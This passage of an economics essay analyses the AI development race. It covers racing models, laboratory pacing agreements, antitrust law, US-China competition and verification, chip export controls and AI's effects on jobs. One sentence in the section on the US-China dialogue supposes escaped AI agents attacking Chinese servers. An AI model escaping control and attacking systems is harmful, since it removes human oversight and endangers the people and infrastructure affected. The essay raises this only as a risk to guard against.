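| A common rule for all three | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, although he does not print it.)

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points over the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. Making the laboratories count all their hazard first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the distortions multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of its hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed,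 the gap is much smaller, and the contest explains 69% of it if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average.

The common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, which excludes customers waiting for better models and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm, so the 69-month delay is not necessarily best for society. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule gives 7.7% of compute to capability research and still leaves a 47% risk.

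Gan has no measurement of how much an early arrival improves a laboratory's prospects. He assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and works out how strong the contest must be to explain that share. No strength of contest would explain it if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, if a 12-month pause would leave that chance above about 49%, or if state risk makes up more than about 79% of the hazard.

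These failures don't mean that laboratories would slow down. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, discounting and the shared hazard alone would lead them to put more than 50% of their compute into research, so the contest isn't needed to explain the race. If the takeoff period is 12 months and the contest keeps its original strength, they put in 95%, the most the model allows. The 11.8% limit is still awkward, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. But those estimates aren't specifically for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is loose.

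### One laboratory's restraint

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the 0.06% set by the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved if all three followed the rule. Rivals might not respond at all to a smaller cut. In Gan's model, they respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and by speeding up if it is small, and his baseline lies exactly on the boundary between the two.

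A promise by all three would be hard to keep for the same reason. On his figures, each laboratory's expected payoff under the common rule is about 3.3 times what it gets from racing. But a laboratory that broke the rule alone and went back to 50% would arrive 51 months before its rivals and win the prize about 96% of the time. Its expected payoff would rise by 41%, even though the chance of catastrophe would increase from 6% to 39%.

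Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of arriving first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, if one firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down as well. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing when outsiders cannot see how a laboratory uses its compute.

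Both models imply that more competitors make the race faster. In Gan's model, a race between two laboratories would take 28 months and carry a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a race among four would take under 15 months and carry an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because some of the extra goes to safety. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few laboratories.

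There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits the theory's prediction that a laggard is the hardest to restrain, though a laboratory's board has much more at stake and more time to think than the participants did.

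### When rivals can hold each other back

Laboratories in Gan's model choose their research share once and cannot react to one another. Real laboratories can observe and respond to their competitors, which gives restraint a better chance. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would prefer to pause if every competitor did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why laboratories don't pause. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped.

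Suppose another month of development would raise a laboratory's profits by 3% if its rival stopped. While the chance of disaster that month is below 3%, the laboratory continues whatever its rival does. Above 3%, it wants to stop if its rival will stop too. If each laboratory can see immediately when the other stops, both stop when the chance reaches 3%, because whichever stops first knows that the other will follow. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, both may continue until a disaster occurs.

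The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that no firm gains by abandoning alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or never. Faster detection can make the outcome worse in this case, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and then neither stops first.

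Firms can show restraint without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time, while safety improves at a fixed pace. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%, and safety advances at 60% of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety, they grow by 3%. With a constant hazard whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on its size:

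- Below 2% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms race.
- Between 2% and 8%, either racing or pacing can last. Pacing holds because each firm expects a race if it breaks away. Racing holds because a firm that slows alone gives up its lead and gets little safety for it.
- Above 8%, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm does better by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't.

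Restraint is therefore easiest when the danger is large and both firms know it. Laboratories that disagree about the danger may fall under different cases in this list.

Secrecy narrows the middle range, because a laboratory that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rivals notice. In the same example, with a discount rate of 8% and a hazard of 3% a year, pacing lasts only if rivals find out within about 3.3 years. At 2.5% they must find out within 1.7 years, and below 2% pacing fails however quickly they do. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that evaluators who track internal research could help laboratories keep to a shared pace, which is a good argument for starting with the first step of Amodei's plan. However, they study only two firms and assume both know the hazard and the pace of safety exactly.

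### Publishing every finding

Gan considers a more drastic remedy for secrecy, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. All of them would then work from one shared frontier, so none could arrive first and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's models and raise everyone's hazard, so each would have to take the full danger into account. In Gan's model, the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without an enforced speed limit.

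In practice, publication would be delayed or incomplete. A laboratory that released its findings three months late would keep a three-month lead, and one that kept some research private would have a reason to speed up again. Findings would also reach foreign rivals. Publication slows laboratories because it removes much of their private reward for research. The same shortfall in private reward makes invention in a general purpose technology too slow. The slowdown is useful if the danger is as large as Gan assumes, but if the danger is small, full publication would discourage research that society wants.

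### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the industry's main joint commitment so far. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to appoint an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

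Gan finds that safety audits don't slow the race, because they don't limit speed. A laboratory that passes every audit gains as much as before by arriving early. Audits could still push laboratories to do more safety work, but in Gan's model the laboratories respond by racing harder. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories would raise the share used for capabilities from 50% to 75%, taking compute that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

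Gan's result leaves out one way the accord might help. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that outside evaluators can support a slower pace by showing each laboratory what the others are doing. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them. Gan's model also doesn't measure how well audits serve their main purpose, catching dangerous mistakes.

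### Whether a slowdown is a cartel

An agreement among leading companies to compete less should make customers suspicious. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and brings in $300 million a month until a better one replaces it. If competition forces a new model every six months, each model brings in $1.8 billion, for a loss of $200 million. If all the laboratories agree to wait a year, each model brings in $3.6 billion, for a profit of $1.6 billion, even if prices stay the same. No laboratory could do this alone, because its customers would leave.

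Mikhailov, the chief executive of Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that laboratories have a financial reason to slow down, because selling what they already have brings in more money than training new models. Slowing down is especially attractive before a share offering, when investors look closely at margins. Albergotti (2026) similarly suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best pitch to customers.

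Regulation could add to the advantage. Mikhailov also expects a slowdown to invite rules that would hit open-weight and Chinese models, which are undercutting the laboratories' prices. A company that runs its models on its own servers can comply with a requirement to withdraw a dangerous one, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Fixed costs also favor large companies. A $20 million audit would take half the revenue of a company earning $40 million but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion.

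Smaller companies also have less say in the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at an August White House meeting on frontier regulation, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

Supporters of pacing can accept that laboratories have selfish reasons to want it and still defend it, because a selfish motive is compatible with a real danger. A laboratory that believes its industry is heading for disaster has a selfish reason to want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that firms care only about profit.

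Gan points out that a classic cartel also restricts what its members sell, whereas a limit on research compute would free chips to serve customers. He notes that his game has no prices and so cannot show that customers would gain. Part of the money a slowdown saves is a real saving to society. The $2 billion for a skipped model would have been largely wasted if the model had mostly taken customers from a similar one. But the agreement hurts customers if they would have gained more than $2 billion from the model.

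The details of a rule would be better evidence of whose interests it serves than its supporters' motives. A cap on training leaves the extra profit it creates with the laboratories. If the government auctioned a limited number of training permits instead, it would collect some of that profit and slow research just as much. Critics would have good reason to doubt laboratories that welcomed a cap but opposed an auction.

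### Antitrust law

American law treats some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harms to competition against their benefits. Safety arguments don't fit easily into this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe construction. It held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

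In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. An agreement among AI laboratories to delay better models would look similar, although the laboratories would be trying to prevent harm, while the carmakers' alleged agreement prolonged it.

Joint work on safety carries less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to research ventures and standard-setting that qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Laboratories could probably share safety tests on this basis. A promise to do less capability research would probably not qualify, because the act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research. Even under the White House Accord, the signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust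 concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A law that limited the pace of research would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other. This is why Amodei needs the government's help with the second step of his plan. American courts generally allow rivals to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so antitrust law offers little protection if the largest laboratories persuade Congress to write rules that suit them.

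### Prices and access for application sectors

If a slowdown left a few laboratories with more power over prices, application sectors would invest less in adapting to AI. Suppose a hospital could spend 100 redesigning its work around an AI model and expects to earn 180 as a result. If the laboratory charges 40 for the model, the hospital gains 40 overall. But once the hospital has spent the 100, the laboratory could raise its price to 90. The hospital would still pay, because earning 90 is better than earning nothing, but it would end up 10 worse off than if it had never started. A hospital that expects this won't redesign its work. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it discourages co-invention even if the laboratory never raises the price.

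The hospital is protected if it can switch to a rival that still charges 40. At present it often could, since Ramp finds that switching is getting easier and prices are falling. Open-weight models help keep prices down because a company can run one on its own computers or choose among many firms that offer it. Slowdown rules that drove out open-weight developers would weaken this protection, even if the rules did not cover prices.

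Access to a model can matter as much as its price. A laboratory that sells its own legal assistant could run it on the newest model months before selling that model to other legal software companies. A pacing agreement that allowed laboratories to keep using unreleased models would make this easier.

Safety policy and competition policy conflict over how many laboratories there should be. Fewer laboratories would slow the race in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but would leave hospitals and law firms with fewer alternatives. A government that accepted a smaller industry for safety could require laboratories to offer the same terms to every business customer and to give notice before raising prices or withdrawing a model. These rules would reduce hold-up, but regulators would have to judge what counts as the same terms for customers who use a model very differently.

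## Competition between countries

A government can slow only the laboratories on its own territory. The most common objection to a national pause is that rivals abroad would carry on, so the country would give up its lead without slowing global research much. Climate economists have a similar worry about carbon taxes, which can drive factories to countries that don't have them. They call the share of the emissions reduction lost this way leakage.

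Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones and pause for twelve months, while the Chinese laboratories keep their usual pace. The Chinese laboratories catch up after six months and are six months ahead by the end. The pause delays the world frontier by only six months, so leakage is 50%. A two-year pause would cause the same delay, with leakage of 75%. On these assumptions, a country acting alone cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead.

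### When the rival depends on the leader

Chinese laboratories might progress more slowly without American ones to follow. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American research halted. It attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

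In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this idea into a formula. Let *G* be the gap between two countries, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months

For example, suppose a follower is six months behind, with progress measured in months of the leader's normal work. Each month, the follower makes 0.2 months of progress through its own research and 0.8 by copying 13.3% of the gap, so it matches the leader's speed. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less to copy. The follower is still almost two months behind after half a year and catches up only after twelve months. A one-year pause would therefore delay the world frontier by the whole year. In a second year, the follower would add only about 2.4 months of progress, because it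 would have nothing left to copy.

Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's estimates that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured this share directly. In his full model, where better AI speeds up research, the leader could stay ahead while putting less than 1% of its compute into capability research. That is probably too optimistic, because the follower in the model never changes its plans. A real country that had copied to save resources could move people and chips into its own research once it ran out of things to copy.

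The AI Futures Project also argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so China might steal whatever they build in a race. Slowing down to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. This depends on companies using the time for security and on the government noticing early enough that China is close.

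The form of the slowdown also matters. In Gan's scenario, if the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall chance of one. A rule that laboratories may use only older models in their research has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

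### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

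Britain's AI Security Institute reports similar figures for hacking and other cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

A newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did less well against its American contemporaries in tests by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if American models refuse the hardest hacking requests, because their outputs would then contain no answers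 to those requests for K3 to learn from.

The gap between US and Chinese models looks smallest when people judge ordinary conversations. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the two countries' top models. Stanford HAI reproduces a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic scored 1,503 in March and Alibaba 1,449, so under the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. The gap could still be large on tasks that most voters never try.

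All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American laboratories hold back their best models, as they did for part of 2026, the measured gap will shrink even if the real one doesn't. Holding models back also gives rivals less to distil. The estimate of a year to catch up isn't based on direct measurement, because no leading country has ever halted frontier AI research.

### Limits on chips

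The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Fewer chips should slow the follower's own research. In the earlier example, halving the speed of that research would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.5. Better security that halved the rate of copying would do the same, and both together would lengthen it to 24 months. The effect is larger in Gan's full model, where a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

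It is less clear whether the controls deny China that much compute. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while developing their own chips and were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As an official defending the policy, Bessent is not a neutral judge of it.

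The government has also had to close gaps in its rules, which let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect three days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, and that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

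Economists have better evidence on what export controls cost the sellers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that American suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. They found no sign that the suppliers moved this business to America or its allies, and the affected companies lost $130 billion in market value. The study covers technology exports in general and doesn't measure how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. The narrowing gap in cyber tasks doesn't show this either, since the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

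Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that would get the chips.

### Does being first matter?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much a lead in invention is worth. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains a lasting economic advantage from a general purpose technology by spreading it through many industries. This takes decades and depends more on many engineers with ordinary skills than on a few brilliant inventors. The rival view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits.

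Ding's first case is Britain during the Industrial Revolution. France had excellent elite schools of science, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and adapt machinery across its industries. The case is evidence that skills matter, but Britain also made many of the key inventions, so it is unclear how much of its success came from inventing first and how much from adopting widely.

The rise of the United States before the First World War is a better test. Germany led in chemicals and was strong in electrical equipment, while American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from guns to sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to a common standard. But the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, which would have helped it regardless of how its colleges trained engineers.

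His last case is Japan, which took much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But the United States adopted computers more widely and trained more software engineers, and Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding's theory could explain the stall, but so could the collapse of Japanese property and share prices. The three cases make the theory plausible, but they don't prove it because the outcomes had so many other possible causes.

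If Ding is right, the United States would lose little of its economic advantage in a frontier pause that left existing models in use, as long as its firms kept adopting them. China would likewise gain little from equally good models unless its firms adopted them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests a version of pacing that closely follows this logic. Under its proposal, if automated AI research became too dangerous, the government would encourage companies to move people and compute from it into applications and services for customers.

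Ding's theory is harder to apply to AI that speeds up AI research. An early lead in such AI might compound, whereas a lead in steam engines did not, because steam engines could not design better ones. In Gan's scenario, a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader. At the start of the takeoff period, it trails by about 6% of the distance between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. By the time the leader has covered that distance, the follower has covered only 29% of it, so the gap in capability is about twelve times as large.

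A lead that size could matter for cyberattacks or weapons long before any industry had reorganised around AI. Very capable AI might also do much of the engineering and worker training that made earlier technologies slow to spread, so a large skilled workforce would be less of an advantage. Laws, factories and hospital routines would still take time to change, and followers might keep copying quickly. Ding's argument is a good reason not to fear a pause at roughly today's capabilities, but it is weaker for the takeoff period, when the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down.

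### What governments and their critics want

Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up. TechRadar's September article *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (super intelligence, his preferred term for AI). He added that the technology had some bad elements to manage, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

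Beijing called the American companies' appeals for pacing "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". It was responding partly to Amodei's September essay, in which he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Since July, Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries use it. This suits China, whose companies make many of the leading open-weight models. A country that is behind also has reason to distrust an agreement that would freeze the current ranking.

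American critics made the argument about rivals as soon as the 2023 letter appeared. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole wrote in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that a unilateral halt could erode American advantages. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty had no inspections, so the example is a stronger argument against trusting promises than against an agreement that each side can check.

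The AI Futures Project wants a verified agreement between the United States and China, which it thinks could gain years or even decades. A slowdown by the United States alone would gain at most about a year. Under the project's Plan A, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only at audited sites.

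### Whether an agreement could last

Gan asks how long two countries would keep such an agreement. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because the cheating country then expects 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about the 2.5 it would get by pausing.

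Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme can close the same gap faster. Inspectors must then find the programme sooner, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain from cooperating |
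|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The agreement fails after about 19 months, far less than the five years in Plan A. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting at all. Making inspection cheaper is therefore valuable even before any agreement exists, which supports IFP's proposal that CAISI and industry jointly develop verification technology.

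Gan invented the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so the dates are only illustrations. The example also favours the agreement. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two thirds of secret programmes would still go undiscovered. Reducing that share to one in ten would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

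American chip controls may make a verified pause easier to enforce but China less willing to discuss one. If China had as much compute as the United States, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the monitoring needed to deter it would cost about 2.3, too much for any agreement to be possible.

In Gan's scenario, a joint 12-month pause is not much safer than an American one. It reduces the world's chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, compared with 29% if only the United States pauses. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, and a joint 24-month pause would reduce the chance to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff period can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the chance after a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

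### The dialogue since September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to start a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

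On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule six days later, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met again in Shenzhen.

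Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained.

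The military principle doesn't limit research, and neither government has announced a way to check that the other follows it. The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If escaped AI agents attacked Chinese servers, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an American operation. The two governments have not announced inspections of data centres, which any verified pause would need. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

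## Jobs, inequality and the direction of AI research

Governments have negotiated over AI mainly as a matter of security and trade. The 2023 letter calling for a pause also asked whether society should "automate away all the jobs", and raised questions about propaganda, nonhuman minds and loss of control. In *Pause artificial intelligence research?*, Avi Goldfarb examines how far economic models can answer these questions. He concludes from the models that there will certainly be jobs and that long-run productivity growth is almost certain if AI diffuses widely, but that the effect on inequality is very uncertain.

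### Propaganda, nonhuman minds and loss of control

Goldfarb thinks the economics of misinformation is more complicated than popular debate suggests, and that economists have done little research on it. One possibility is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody believes messages and so nobody has a reason to make them truthful. Suppose fake videos become so common that voters ignore every anonymous recording. Forgers then gain nothing by making more, but a witness with a genuine recording cannot convince anyone. Better tools for verifying videos would help, unless people prefer to believe the fakes that suit them. Existing models can produce convincing fakes, so a research pause would help mainly by giving people time to build those tools.

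The letter also warned of nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people. Economists can treat this as competition for scarce resources. If AI systems multiplied and produced far more than people do, they or their owners could bid up the price of land and energy until most people could not afford them. People already own some of these resources, and Goldfarb quotes a proposal to bar them by law from selling, which could preserve their living space whatever happened to prices. This would not help people who own no land, and it assumes that the machines, or whoever controls them, would obey the law.

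The question about loss of control puts that assumption in doubt. Economists can calculate how much risk a given amount of growth would justify, as Jones did, but they have no special knowledge of how large the risk is.

### Will there be jobs?

Goldfarb responds to the letter's question about jobs with "Wrong question!" He prefers to ask separately how people would spend their time if machines did their work and who would receive the income.

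The optimistic view of employment assumes that there will still be work that machines do badly. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth expand. If AI made legal drafting nearly free, people would spend more of their income on services like nursing, and jobs would move there. In the earlier example, where people must do a fifth of all work, those workers become the bottleneck, so their wages could rise several times over.

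This reasoning fails if machines can do everything. People would still have jobs while AI systems were scarce. Suppose one system could earn $500 an hour drafting contracts or $30 an hour answering phones. Its owner would use it for contracts, so a person could answer the phones for up to $30 an hour. But companies would build more systems until even the phones were worth automating. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of $15,000 for a system that does one person's work. If the hardware lasts five years, that comes to $3,000 a year, plus electricity and interest. No employer would pay a person much more than this total for the same work, and a full-time job at the American federal minimum wage pays about $15,000 a year.

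Jobs would then exist only for people willing to work for almost nothing, and most of those jobs would be illegal. Goldfarb's claim about jobs is therefore much more likely to hold if people still do some essential work. If they do none, they would need income from capital or the government. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that labour-saving AI could increase inequality and poverty around the world.

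### The evidence on young workers

AI has not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could speed up, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the group most exposed to AI.

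Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

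The size of the gap depends heavily on the data and on what the researchers adjust for. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups.

| Data | Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP firms observed since 2018, to June 2026 | Nothing | −18 |
| The same | Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| The same | Graduates, interest rates and remote work | −8 |
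| ADP firms observed since 2021, to June 2026 | Nothing | −19 |
| The same | Share of graduates in the occupation | −6 |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | Nothing | −13 |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | Nothing | −2 |

The estimates of −8, −6 and −2 are too uncertain to rule out zero. The gap in the national survey is a sixth of the gap in the ADP data for the same years. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

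Adjusting for education could hide part of AI's effect, because AI seems to be good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. But if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range.

Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler had used online profiles and job advertisements, and the two teams defined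 junior workers differently.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that AI-exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then lost ground. By November 2022 these occupations were roughly back to where they had been before the boom, and they have since fallen about 17 points below that level. If the decline were only the boom unwinding, it should have stopped there. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar falls in young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that November. A Brookings review describes the field as "still in the first inning".

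AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much. Any part AI did cause came from models that already exist, so a research pause would not close the gap. A pause might delay similar losses among experienced workers if replacing their on-the-job knowledge requires better models. Firms would still have little incentive to train beginners, because rivals can hire them away once they have experience.

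### Why inequality is hard to predict

Goldfarb notes that computers and the internet increased inequality even though many of their inventors meant to give people new abilities. AI's inventors more often set out to copy what people already do, yet AI might reduce inequality. In the call-centre experiment, the least skilled staff gained the most from an AI assistant. But being more productive does not guarantee beginners jobs. SIEPR reports that in several occupations, including customer service, employment has fallen among young workers while remaining stable or growing among older ones. Unless demand for support grows, a company whose beginners work a third faster can hire fewer of them.

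*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models how AI's effect on inequality depends on whether the AI can work on its own. In the model, AI that can only assist mostly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, because it helps them solve problems that once needed an expert. Autonomous AI mostly benefits the most knowledgeable, because it can do the routine work itself and pass the hard cases to experts, whose time becomes more valuable. Total output in the model is higher with autonomous AI.

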